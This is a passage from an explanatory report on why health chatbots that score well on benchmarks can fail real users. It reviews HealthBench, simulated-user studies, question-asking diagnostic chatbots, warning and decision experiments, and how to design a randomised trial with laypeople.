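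Neither team tested real users. Language models wrote the "patient-style" messages, and each conversation ended after one reply. OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT Health asks follow-up questions and people answer them, but neither experiment tested whether that would have saved the asthma patient. Testing that would require giving the case to laypeople, letting them talk to the chatbot for as long as they wanted, and recording whether they decided to go to hospital.

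### Grading replies against doctors' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench avoids the forced choice by grading whole replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 262 physicians listed types of situation, which OpenAI turned into 5,000 artificial conversations. According to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard*, the benchmark has 48,562 criteria, covering matters such as accuracy, communication and handling emergencies.

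Each conversation stops at a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Another language model then checks that reply against the criteria for the conversation. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which are negative if it describes something harmful or wrong. The score is

points earned ÷ total of all the positive points available

The student with carbon monoxide poisoning asked about stress and ibuprofen. Under criteria invented for this example, a reply to her would earn 10 points for asking whether anyone else at home is ill, 8 for mentioning carbon monoxide, 5 for explaining the risks of daily ibuprofen and 2 for plain language. It would lose 9 points for telling her that stress is definitely the cause.

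One reply includes a plain-language question about whether anyone else at home is ill, and scores 12 ÷ 25 = 48%. Another lists carbon monoxide fourth among possible causes, explains the risks of ibuprofen and is easy to read. It scores 15 ÷ 25 = 60%. But the student may well skip the fourth item on a list, while she would probably answer the question, revealing that two housemates have the same headache. So the reply with the lower score could be the one that gets her to leave the house.

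Doctors could fix this example by giving the chatbot's question more points, but they wouldn't know how many it deserves without seeing what people do after each reply. HealthBench can reward a chatbot for asking a good question, but no one answers the question, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether people understand the advice or follow it.

HealthBench scores have risen quickly. LLM Stats lists 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The free version of ChatGPT has improved too. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant, its free default model in June, did about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests.

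Models still score much lower on HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations. In June 2026, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard* page ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first of three models, with a length-adjusted score of about 33%. An earlier model, o3, had scored 31.6% without that adjustment. This is weak evidence that progress has stalled, because the site doesn't list who graded GPT-5.6 Sol's replies.

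These percentages don't show how often a model is right. HealthBench Professional, a related test for clinical work, includes replies that doctors wrote without AI. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists a score of 43.7 for the doctors, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. The doctors lost points because they left out things that the criteria reward, not because they were wrong more than half the time. A model can easily include those things by writing more, so HealthBench Professional deducts points for very long replies.

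The score also depends heavily on which part of HealthBench a developer reports. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-4o scores 32.0% on the whole benchmark, 0.0% on HealthBench Hard and 88.7% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on. In the Oxford trial, at most 34.5% of GPT-4o's users named a relevant condition. The similarity to the 32.0% score is a coincidence, because that score is a percentage of points awarded for replies rather than a percentage of users. To test whether HealthBench predicts how users fare, researchers would need user trials of many models with different HealthBench scores.

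### The same question can get a different reply

Automated tests may also miss how a model behaves in the product. Researchers usually send the questions through an API, a connection for software, whereas the public uses an app or website with its own hidden instructions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models through both routes, three times each. They later sent the questions to ChatGPT Health.

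| Replies that asked the user for more information | API | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 54% | 76% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 52% | – |

GPT-5.3 asked questions less often through the API than in the chatbot product, while GPT-5.4 asked them more often, so researchers can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment. The difference matters because laypeople often leave out facts unless the chatbot asks for them. The replication of the ChatGPT Health study used APIs, so its models may have behaved differently from the chatbots that people use.

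The medical content varied less between routes. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests and other medical concepts that each reply added, then divided the number of concepts that two replies shared by the number that appeared in either. For GPT-5.3, this overlap averaged 65% between replies from the same route and 62% between the API and ChatGPT. So most of the variation came from asking the same question again, and only a little from the route. A test that asks each question once can easily miss advice that another user would get.

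The audit didn't check which replies were correct, and it used single questions with no chat history or medical records. Chat history and medical records could make the replies people get at home differ even more from what researchers see. ChatGPT Health also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about someone else's health. A test of ChatGPT Health therefore may not apply to a parent who asks about a sick child.

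### Letting a language model play the user

A simulated user can at least answer a chatbot's questions. Bean and colleagues repeated the Oxford trial with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They gave it a vignette and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, and keep its messages short. It discussed each of the ten cases ten times with each of the three chatbots.

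| | Chatbot alone | Simulated user with chatbot | Real user with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | at most 34.5% |
| Chose the right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | at most 44.2% |

Real users identified conditions less accurately than the chatbots did alone, and the simulation reproduced a little over half of that drop. It reproduced none of the drop for dispositions, so a developer who relied on the simulated conversations would have concluded that people chose the right level of care as often as the chatbots did alone.

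The simulated users also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. If ten people each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of one another, the probability of such a result would be

0.4¹⁰ + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Running the simulation ten times was therefore closer to asking one person ten times than to asking ten people.

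An optimistic simulation could still be useful if it showed which cases people find hardest. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line through the results for each chatbot's ten cases. For dispositions, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated users did 30 points better on one case than on another, real users did about 10 points better. For conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, which shows no sign of a relationship. With only ten cases per chatbot, the margins of error are wide, and the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship.

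### Why simulated users do too well

Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge. Suppose it plays the student with the headache, and its instructions mention that her housemates are ill too. It has learned from many medical texts that this is a clue, so it will probably pass the fact on, although the real student left it out. GPT-4o can also recognise the right answer in a list that would confuse her.

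Developers also train language models to write clearly and follow instructions, which makes the models unusually good at asking for help. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated user of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Even when the simulated user was told to be brief or shown examples of real messages, a program trained to tell simulated users from real ones could still do so easily.

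In a much larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than people and gave all the details early. When the customer service system made a mistake, people tended to object, while the simulators tried something else without objecting. These differences made the system look more successful than it was with people.

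The researchers combined six measures of behaviour, success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. On the behaviour measures, a simulator that does something exactly as often as people do scores 100, and one that does it twice as often scores 67. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

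Even so, some simulators gave roughly the right success rates. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and found that success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by about 10 points on average, compared with about 8 points between different groups of people. For GPT-5.1, a newer model, the difference was 17 points. GPT-4o predicted fairly well how often the system succeeded, although it wrote very little like a customer. Customer service may be an easier case than medicine, because people usually know which order they want to return and so have less to leave out.

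### Training simulators on real conversations

ChatBench tested whether real conversations could make a simulated user more realistic. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play a person with a test question to answer, first with instructions alone and then after training on the human participants' messages and final answers. They used 237 of the 396 questions for training and tested the simulator on the rest, counting only questions that at least five people had answered with the same chatbot.

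The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on a question matched real users' accuracy. The average error is the typical difference between the two on a single question.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o users | Correlation, Llama users | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 and 40 |
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 and 20 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 and 23 |
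| Simulated user, trained | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 and 17 |

Before training, the simulator rarely made the mistakes that people make, and it gave far too many questions perfect scores. Training raised the correlation from about 0.4 to about 0.65 and brought the spread of scores closer to the real spread.

However, much of that gain only made up for the untrained simulator's weakness. Pasting the question into the chatbot, with no simulated user, gave scores that correlated better with real users' accuracy than the untrained simulator's did. The trained simulator's correlation was higher than this simpler method's by 0.14 for GPT-4o and only 0.04 for Llama. Its predictions were still off by 15 to 17 points on a typical question, partly because a handful of human answers gives only a rough measure of people's accuracy.

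*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also suggests that training simulators on real conversations helps more than giving them better instructions. The study used simulators to train chatbots and then tested the chatbots with 283 people. Training with a model that had only been told to play a user made no measurable difference, as people preferred the trained chatbot to the original 51% of the time. When the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, they preferred the trained chatbot 58% of the time. Using a larger model helped only the simulator that had learned from real messages.

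*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) examines whether a chatbot fails with simulated users when it would fail with real ones. Its method turns records of real sessions into instructions for a simulator. The resulting simulators matched real success rates and failures better than simulators with invented personalities did. Most of the sessions came from customer support, but the method also worked for mathematics tutoring and document writing.

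Simulators are also getting cheaper, but they remain easy to tell from people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to simulate users. It produced 100 usable conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its messages were clearly less natural than those of real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones across 16 kinds of chatbot use and warns that simulators may still make chatbots look better than they are. It also found that simulators missed some behaviour specific to particular uses, so one that imitates shoppers well may not imitate patients well.

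A trained simulator could help a developer compare many small changes to a chatbot without recruiting people for each one. But ChatBench tested its simulator only with the two chatbots that appeared in the simulator's training conversations. People may write differently to a chatbot that asks more questions or gives shorter answers, and a simulator trained on older conversations may not reflect that. The developer would have to compare some of the simulator's results with those of real users before trusting it with a new chatbot.

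## Do newer models or better-designed chatbots close the gap?

Chatbots that interview people before answering produce more accurate lists of possible illnesses, but there is little evidence that people then make better decisions. Newer models may also narrow the gap, but no published trial appears to have tested whether laypeople judge symptoms better with a 2026 model than with a search engine or no help. Most trials run in 2025 and 2026 scored the chatbot's output or measured users' satisfaction or trust.

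### What to expect from newer models

The most direct test will probably be a Chinese trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which enrolled 6,360 people. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, describes the design. Each person reads one of 48 vignettes, lists up to three possible causes and chooses how soon to get care. They then use a search engine, DeepSeek v3 or DeepSeek r1, and answer again. The researchers also gave the vignettes to four models alone and to 33 doctors, so they can measure both uplift and an interaction gap.

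The trial finished in July 2025, but no results seem to have appeared. One of its rules may favour the chatbot, because the researchers exclude participants who finish in under three minutes with a search engine or under six minutes with DeepSeek. If chatting doesn't naturally take twice as long, this removes more of the hasty participants from the chatbot group. Both DeepSeek models also date from around the start of 2025, so the results will be weak evidence about the models people use now.

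Until there are trials with current models, two expectations are reasonable. A stronger model might mostly help people who describe their problems badly, by prompting them for missing facts and inferring more from vague messages. Or it might improve mainly at responding to clear descriptions, which would help only people who already provide them.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that 40% of people describe their case clearly and 60% leave out something important. An older model shows the right answer to 95% of the first group and 45% of the second:

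0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 65%

If a new model is perfect on clear descriptions but no better on vague ones, the total rises only to 67%. If it stays at 95% on clear descriptions but reaches 80% on vague ones by asking good questions, the total rises to 86%. A benchmark made of complete questions would measure only the first improvement, although the second is much larger.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models close the gap. OpenAI says its newer models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as GPT-4o did. But in ChatBench, one model scored 25 points higher than another when tested alone, while its users scored only 5 to 9 points higher than the weaker model's users. Newer models also still lose much of their accuracy when they receive facts one message at a time.

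### Chatbots that ask before they answer

Current systems can ask for the facts they need. In October 2026, Microsoft AI published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and described it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and generalist doctors each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

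A simulated case doesn't settle how a layperson would fare, because someone has already established the facts that the system asks for. A case file can record exposure to carbon monoxide, but the student with the two-week headache would probably say she hadn't been exposed, because she doesn't know that her boiler is leaking. She could easily say whether her housemates have headaches too. Real people also misunderstand questions, lose patience and disbelieve the diagnosis, and they can't order a blood test from home. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict the failures they saw with real users.

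Google has tested question-asking on people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Gemini, Google's language model. The default version had no instructions about interviewing and let the user lead, much as ordinary Gemini would. Two versions covered the topics doctors learn to ask about, such as when a symptom began, how bad it is and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

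Afterwards, 1,228 people reported a diagnosis from a health professional. Clinicians checked 517 of these cases and counted the chatbot as right if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The versions with standard medical questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that was not significant. All four versions did significantly better than the default, by an average of 27.57% according to Breda and colleagues. The default was right about 59% of the time if that figure is a relative increase, or about 47% if it means percentage points.

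This is good evidence that interviewing people helps a chatbot find the right answer, but the study scored the chatbot's list, not what people believed or did after reading it. Breda and colleagues describe the Oxford result as a fall in the AI's accuracy from 94.9% to 34.5%, although the lower figure is the share of participants who named a relevant condition. Interviewing can recover correct answers that the chatbots never gave, but it doesn't help when people saw the correct answer and disregarded it.

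A rough calculation shows how far that would go. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its Oxford conversations, and at most 53% of people adopted one they had seen. If interviewing had raised the 65.7% by as much as in Google's study, and adoption had stayed the same, the share of people with a right answer would have been at most

relative increase: 0.657 × 1.276 × 0.53 ≈ 44%

increase in points: (0.657 + 0.276) × 0.53 ≈ 49%

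The Oxford control group scored 47%. On this estimate, a good interview would bring chatbot users roughly level with people using a search engine. Users could do better if the interview also led to a shorter, clearer list.

Breda and colleagues also had clinicians write their own lists from the same transcripts, and the chatbot's odds of including the right diagnosis were 2.56 times theirs. The clinicians couldn't ask questions, so this compares how well each interpreted a conversation the chatbot led. The lists were judged against diagnoses that participants reported, and fewer than one in ten of those who completed a conversation reported one. Some may have shown the chatbot's list to their doctor, which could have influenced the diagnosis. Fitbit users may be unusual, but accuracy was similar, at 72.6%, among 1,509 people from a general American survey panel.

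### Getting people to answer the questions

A chatbot's questions help only if people answer them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Wayfinding AI" that another Google team developed through interviews with 33 people who had health questions of their own. In the first round, ten people compared a version that answered immediately with one that asked questions for at least four turns first. Eight preferred the version that asked questions, and one said it was more like talking to a doctor.

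The next version gave longer answers and often put its questions in the middle or at the end. Only one person in ten directly answered them. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't think they needed to reply. One participant said, "It just ends with some rhetorical questions to consider." Yet people said they liked the long answers. The team eventually moved the answer to a separate column, which left only the questions in the main conversation.

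Sayres and colleagues then had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both the Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for Gemini. When people asked about the cause of symptoms, their conversations with the Wayfinding AI averaged 5.0 turns, compared with 3.3 with Gemini, and they more often supplied details in response to a question.

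People found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. But when asked directly, they didn't clearly favor either chatbot for future use or for helping them achieve their goal. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, and told participants not to act on them. The experiment shows that people will tolerate questions from a chatbot and often like them, but it didn't test whether they make better decisions afterwards. The two chatbots also had different layouts, so the separate column may partly explain the higher ratings.

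### Real patients, with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's purpose-built medical interview chatbot, with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE takes a medical history, keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and uses that list to choose its questions. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarises what the patient has said and asks for corrections. That step might catch some of the misunderstandings in the Oxford transcripts, though this study didn't test it separately.

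Each patient used AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis later shown in the medical records for 88 of the 98 patients who attended (90%), and its first suggestion matched that diagnosis for 55 (56%). Physicians who didn't know the source judged AMIE's lists about as good as those of the patients' own clinicians. They rated its treatment plans, which patients never saw, as safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

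Patients had human help before, during and after these conversations. Clinic staff ruled out emergencies beforehand. A doctor watched every chat live by video, ready to stop it, and afterwards discussed it with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient then saw a clinician, who had received the transcript. The study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies, and patients had to speak English and use a computer rather than a phone.

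No doctor had to stop a conversation, but doctors did comment on three. One checked for a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that the date of a past operation was in the future. With only 100 patients, the study could easily have missed a rare but serious error. If such an error occurred in 2% of conversations, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none in 100:

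0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The figures may also slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of clinicians, who may have read AMIE's list beforehand. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary, so not all of them had read the list.

Patients were very satisfied, and their attitudes to AI improved after the chat. But the study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE led to better care. AMIE may well help patients and doctors prepare for a visit. The study couldn't test whether it helps people at home decide if they need a visit, the decision Oxford participants found hardest, because every patient already had an appointment.

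### A questionnaire or a conversation?

Another way to get the facts is to use a questionnaire. Online symptom checkers did this long before language models, usually with fixed answers. A questionnaire ensures that people are asked about every symptom on its list, but they may not find an answer that matches what they feel. A chatbot lets them use their own words, but it must then interpret them correctly.

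Staff at Infermedica, a company that sells symptom checkers, compared a questionnaire with a chatbot on the company's public website. Their paper, *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), analysed 116,890 completed sessions from 2025. Visitors chose which format to use. Both used the same statistical program to select questions and recommend a level of care, so the language model handled only the conversation.

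| | Chatbot | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Finished after starting | 54% | 73% |
| Median time | 8 min 21 s | 4 min 25 s |
| Median symptoms and risk factors recorded | 36 | 32 |
| Answered the survey about what they would do | 31.2% | 5.9% |
| Intended to follow the advice, of those who answered | 34.3% | 29.2% |
| Intended to follow advice to go to an emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Intended to follow advice to call an ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

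The chatbot recorded more facts than the questionnaire, especially about stress and mental health. Much of the extra information probably came from one open question about recent changes in the person's life, which the questionnaire didn't include. Some of the extra facts may also have been wrong. In an internal check at Infermedica, only 73% of the symptoms and other details that the language model extracted from people's messages were correct. Marecka and colleagues didn't have clinicians review the sessions, so nobody knows which version gave better advice.

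People who used the chatbot were more likely to say they would follow its advice, but far more of them also gave up before receiving any. If everyone who finished had answered the survey in the same way as those who did, then out of every 100 people who started, the number who received advice and intended to follow it would be

chatbot: 100 × 0.54 × 0.343 ≈ 19

questionnaire: 100 × 0.73 × 0.292 ≈ 21

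By this measure, the questionnaire does slightly better overall. The chatbot would still be ahead on advice to go to an emergency department, by about 13 to 8, assuming the same share of people finish in emergencies. These figures are rough because people chose their own version and few questionnaire users answered the survey.

The low share of people who intended to follow emergency advice matters more than the difference between the versions. Even among chatbot users, about three-quarters of those told to go to an emergency department didn't intend to go. Some of the advice may have been over-cautious, and some people may have been testing the site with invented symptoms. But if many of these recommendations were right, most of the benefit was lost after the system had gathered the facts and given a clear answer.

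### Warnings about what AI gets wrong

Most chatbots carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either that short warning or a series of cards. Each card described a risk and gave an example of a health conversation in which the AI replied inappropriately. Some people saw cards about the risks of AI in general, and others saw cards about risks specific to health. Some also saw an explanation of how language models work.

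The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference. People who saw the cards also became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, though they still preferred the chatbot for company when lonely.

The cards did not significantly change how confident people were about deciding when to use AI, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to increase confidence. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them. In an exploratory analysis, seeing the cards was associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower confidence among people who dislike analytical thinking.

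Lower trust is an improvement only if people become more sceptical of wrong advice than of right advice. This experiment can't show whether they did, because everyone read the same prepared conversations and nobody had to accept or reject an answer. In the Oxford trial, people often failed to adopt right answers they had seen, so a warning that lowers trust in all advice could make that worse. A warning about a particular weakness might be more useful, for example that a chatbot may not ask about other people in the house. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a warning tied to the advice the user was reading.

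### Giving advice or encouraging reflection

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, measured people's choices with and without AI in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In the experiment, 3,793 adults in the UK and the US answered questions designed to provoke common errors of judgement. One group had no AI. A second could choose to consult a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that BIT had instructed to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

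In one question, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and were then offered a better room at the library for free. Money already spent shouldn't affect the choice, but people were more likely to keep the hotel room if they had paid $300 than if they had paid $30. In another, a taxi driver arrived late after taking the route that is less often late, and people had to choose a route for the next trip. A third mentioned a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then asked how many babies are born in the US each day (about 9,900).

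| Effect of the irrelevant fact | No AI | Had to consult the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on the hotel | 29 points | 16 points |
| One late arrival | 32 points | 10 points |
| Random number (median estimate of births) | 24,000 | 2,000 |

All three effects were significantly smaller among people who had to consult the chatbot. Neither optional advice nor the reflective version significantly reduced the effect of money already spent. After the late arrival, people who got direct advice were also less swayed than those in the other two chatbot groups. So for these problems, a direct answer worked better than encouragement to think.

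The reflective version had a distinct effect only on a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five. It led people who considered diverting a train before pushing a man in front of one to answer the two cases more consistently. This may not be an improvement, since there are serious moral arguments for treating the cases differently.

Direct advice also made one error worse. BIT offered people a cheap online magazine subscription or an expensive one with both print and online access. Half also saw a print-only subscription at the same high price, a decoy meant to make the combined offer look like a bargain. The decoy pushed people who had to consult the chatbot towards the combined offer, but not people without AI. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot could correctly explain the decoy's effect and then recommend the combined offer as the most logical choice.

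These results are encouraging, but the chatbot had an easier task than it often would in giving health or legal advice. BIT had given it each question and the context in advance, so people didn't have to describe anything. Most of the questions also had a clearly better answer, which the chatbot could state directly. The experiment shows that people will use good advice when a chatbot has all the facts and gives them a clear recommendation. A pharmacy or a court could sometimes give the chatbot the facts from a prescription or an eviction notice, but a person with a new symptom would still have to describe it.

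Uneven drop-out also weakens the comparison. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective version. The chatbot took up to ten seconds to reply, so those who stayed may have been more patient and careful than average, which could explain some of their better answers.

The benefit lasted only while people had the chatbot. At the end, BIT took it away and gave everyone two new problems, one about a cinema ticket they had already paid for and one about gym memberships that included a decoy. People who had used the chatbot did no better on either problem than people who had never had it.

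## How should a trial with real users be designed?

To learn whether a chatbot helps people make a better decision, researchers have to plan the trial around that decision. Suppose a regional health service is considering a website chatbot for adults who have new symptoms and aren't sure whether they need care today.

### State the decision first

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a template for reporting what a trial found. The health service can fill it in before recruiting anyone: "Among adults in the region with new symptoms, offering the chatbot changed the share who chose the right level of care by X percentage points over Y weeks, compared with what they would otherwise have used." If the service can't complete that sentence, it doesn't yet know whom to recruit or what to compare. It should also decide how large an improvement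 would justify the cost, because that determines how many people the trial needs. This example assumes ten percentage points.

The sentence is about choosing care rather than naming an illness because people often want help with that choice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

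### Which groups to compare

A trial with three groups of people, called arms, plus a test of the model on the same cases, would give the health service most of the information it needs. The results in the table are invented.

| Arm | Help with the case | Right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources | Whatever they would use at home | 43% |
| Chatbot | The chatbot, set up as it would be on the website | 48% |
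| Right answer supplied | The doctors' recommendation, shown as the chatbot's reply | 75% |
| Model alone | No person; the model gets the full case many times | 85% |

The uplift is 5 points and the interaction gap is 37 points. A quarter of the people who received the right answer still chose something else, so giving the chatbot more medical knowledge wouldn't help them. The 27 points between the chatbot users' 48% and this group's 75% reflect earlier problems: the chatbot lacked a fact, gave wrong advice, or made the right advice hard to pick out from other suggestions. This split is rough, because a chatbot that gives arguments for its advice may persuade more people than a single message does. Participants should learn afterwards that the researchers wrote the reply.

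A German trial came close to the arm in which participants are given the right answer. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, had 600 people read a description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Each person then read a reply from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms, so participants couldn't make the reply worse by describing the case badly. Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT.

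ChatGPT was therefore not useful to people even when they didn't have to describe the symptoms. But some of its replies were wrong, so we can't tell from these totals how often people got bad advice and how often they ignored good advice. Kopka and colleagues also report how often people followed right and wrong advice, but these counts are inconsistent with their other results. They list 170 cases in which Ada users started out wrong and received right advice, although only about 141 of the 301 people in that group started out wrong. A trial could measure more directly how often people follow right advice by giving everyone in one arm the right answer.

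*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines with built-in AI can expose control groups to it. The health service wants that exposure in its comparison because people at home use the same search engines. Researchers who want to compare AI with no AI at all would have to block the control group's access to both AI summaries and chatbots.

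Some participants will use a forbidden tool anyway. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind. One of their suggestions is an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to using one without penalty. Researchers could then drop those participants from a secondary analysis, but the main analysis should still count everyone in the arm they were assigned to (intention-to-treat analysis). People who turn to a chatbot against instructions may have found the case unusually hard, so removing them could make the control group look better than it was.

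### Whom to recruit and what to pay them

Online panels are fast, but their members may not resemble the people who will use the chatbot. In the German trial, participants were about 31 years old on average and more than half had a university degree. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) cites a national survey which found that 58.8% of German adults have inadequate health literacy, meaning that they struggle to understand and use health information. A chatbot could help people like the trial's participants but confuse adults with inadequate health literacy.

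The health service could recruit in waiting rooms, libraries and advice centres, and offer the cases as audio recordings for people who read poorly. It should also be careful with quality checks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends attention checks and language proficiency tests to remove unsuitable participants. But a trick instruction hidden in a long paragraph catches slow readers as well as careless people, and the slow readers may be the people the service most needs to hear from.

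Experience with AI matters too. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice may gain little from a chatbot but succeed with it after six months of practice. Researchers can measure literacy and AI experience beforehand, group people by both, and randomise within each group so that no arm gets more of the skilled users by chance.

Pay should reward effort, and the bonus and time limit should be the same in every arm. A flat fee gives participants a reason to finish quickly, which may hurt the chatbot arm more because a conversation takes longer than a guess. Kopka and colleagues paid €0.53 for about four minutes and added €0.06 if the final decision was right. ChatBench's bonus had little effect, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may change performance dramatically, so a small pilot is the best way to find out how much a bonus matters for a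 given task.

### Written cases or people's own problems?

Vignettes are safe and have known answers, but they lose the realism of patients describing their own symptoms. Using patients' own words restores some of it. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) collected two weeks of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. They drew posts at random until they had 45 that matched the mix of complaints people usually enter into symptom checkers. They changed the text only to correct typing errors and convert units. Two doctors independently judged how urgent each case was, then settled their disagreements.

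Laypeople, symptom checkers and language models were all more accurate on the new set than on an older set of vignettes written by clinicians. They also showed a stronger tendency to over-triage, and different systems performed best. A health service choosing between two chatbots could therefore pick a different one depending on who wrote the cases. However, if a Reddit post leaves out a relevant fact, participants can't supply it when the chatbot asks. One remedy is to give participants a sheet of further facts that they can consult only if the chatbot asks.

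Trials in which people bring their own symptoms to a language model are still rare. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviewed 19 studies. Four of them tested language models, and none of those four had patients enter their own symptoms. Google's SymptomAI study has since done this, but it scored the chatbot's list rather than people's decisions. People with real symptoms have realistic motives and leave realistic gaps in what they say. But researchers have to establish the right answer afterwards, from a clinician's assessment or later records, and they need more participants because every case is different. They are also responsible for participants who may be seriously ill.

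Even a realistic single session misses what happens later. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks about using language models for their own health. They used the models to weigh decisions, prepare for and make sense of appointments, learn medical terms, and find comfort. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether any of this helped, but it suggests that one conversation about one symptom covers only part of how patients use these models.

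*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for studying people over time. It argues that standard tests cover isolated replies, treat all users as alike, and measure what a model writes instead of how it affects people. Some harms, such as a habit of relying on a chatbot instead of getting professional help, build up even though each reply looks harmless.

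Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers choose scenarios based on what users are trying to achieve, trace how a particular model behaviour affects people, and then decide how much human participation the question needs. Chat logs are realistic and plentiful but rarely show what causes an outcome. Controlled studies can show this, though they are artificial and expensive. Simulations can replace human participants where a test might hurt vulnerable people, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that they can understate the differences between groups. The health service can use simulated users to find faults in the website before the trial, but the trial should score decisions made by real people.

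### Score the decision by the harm it could do

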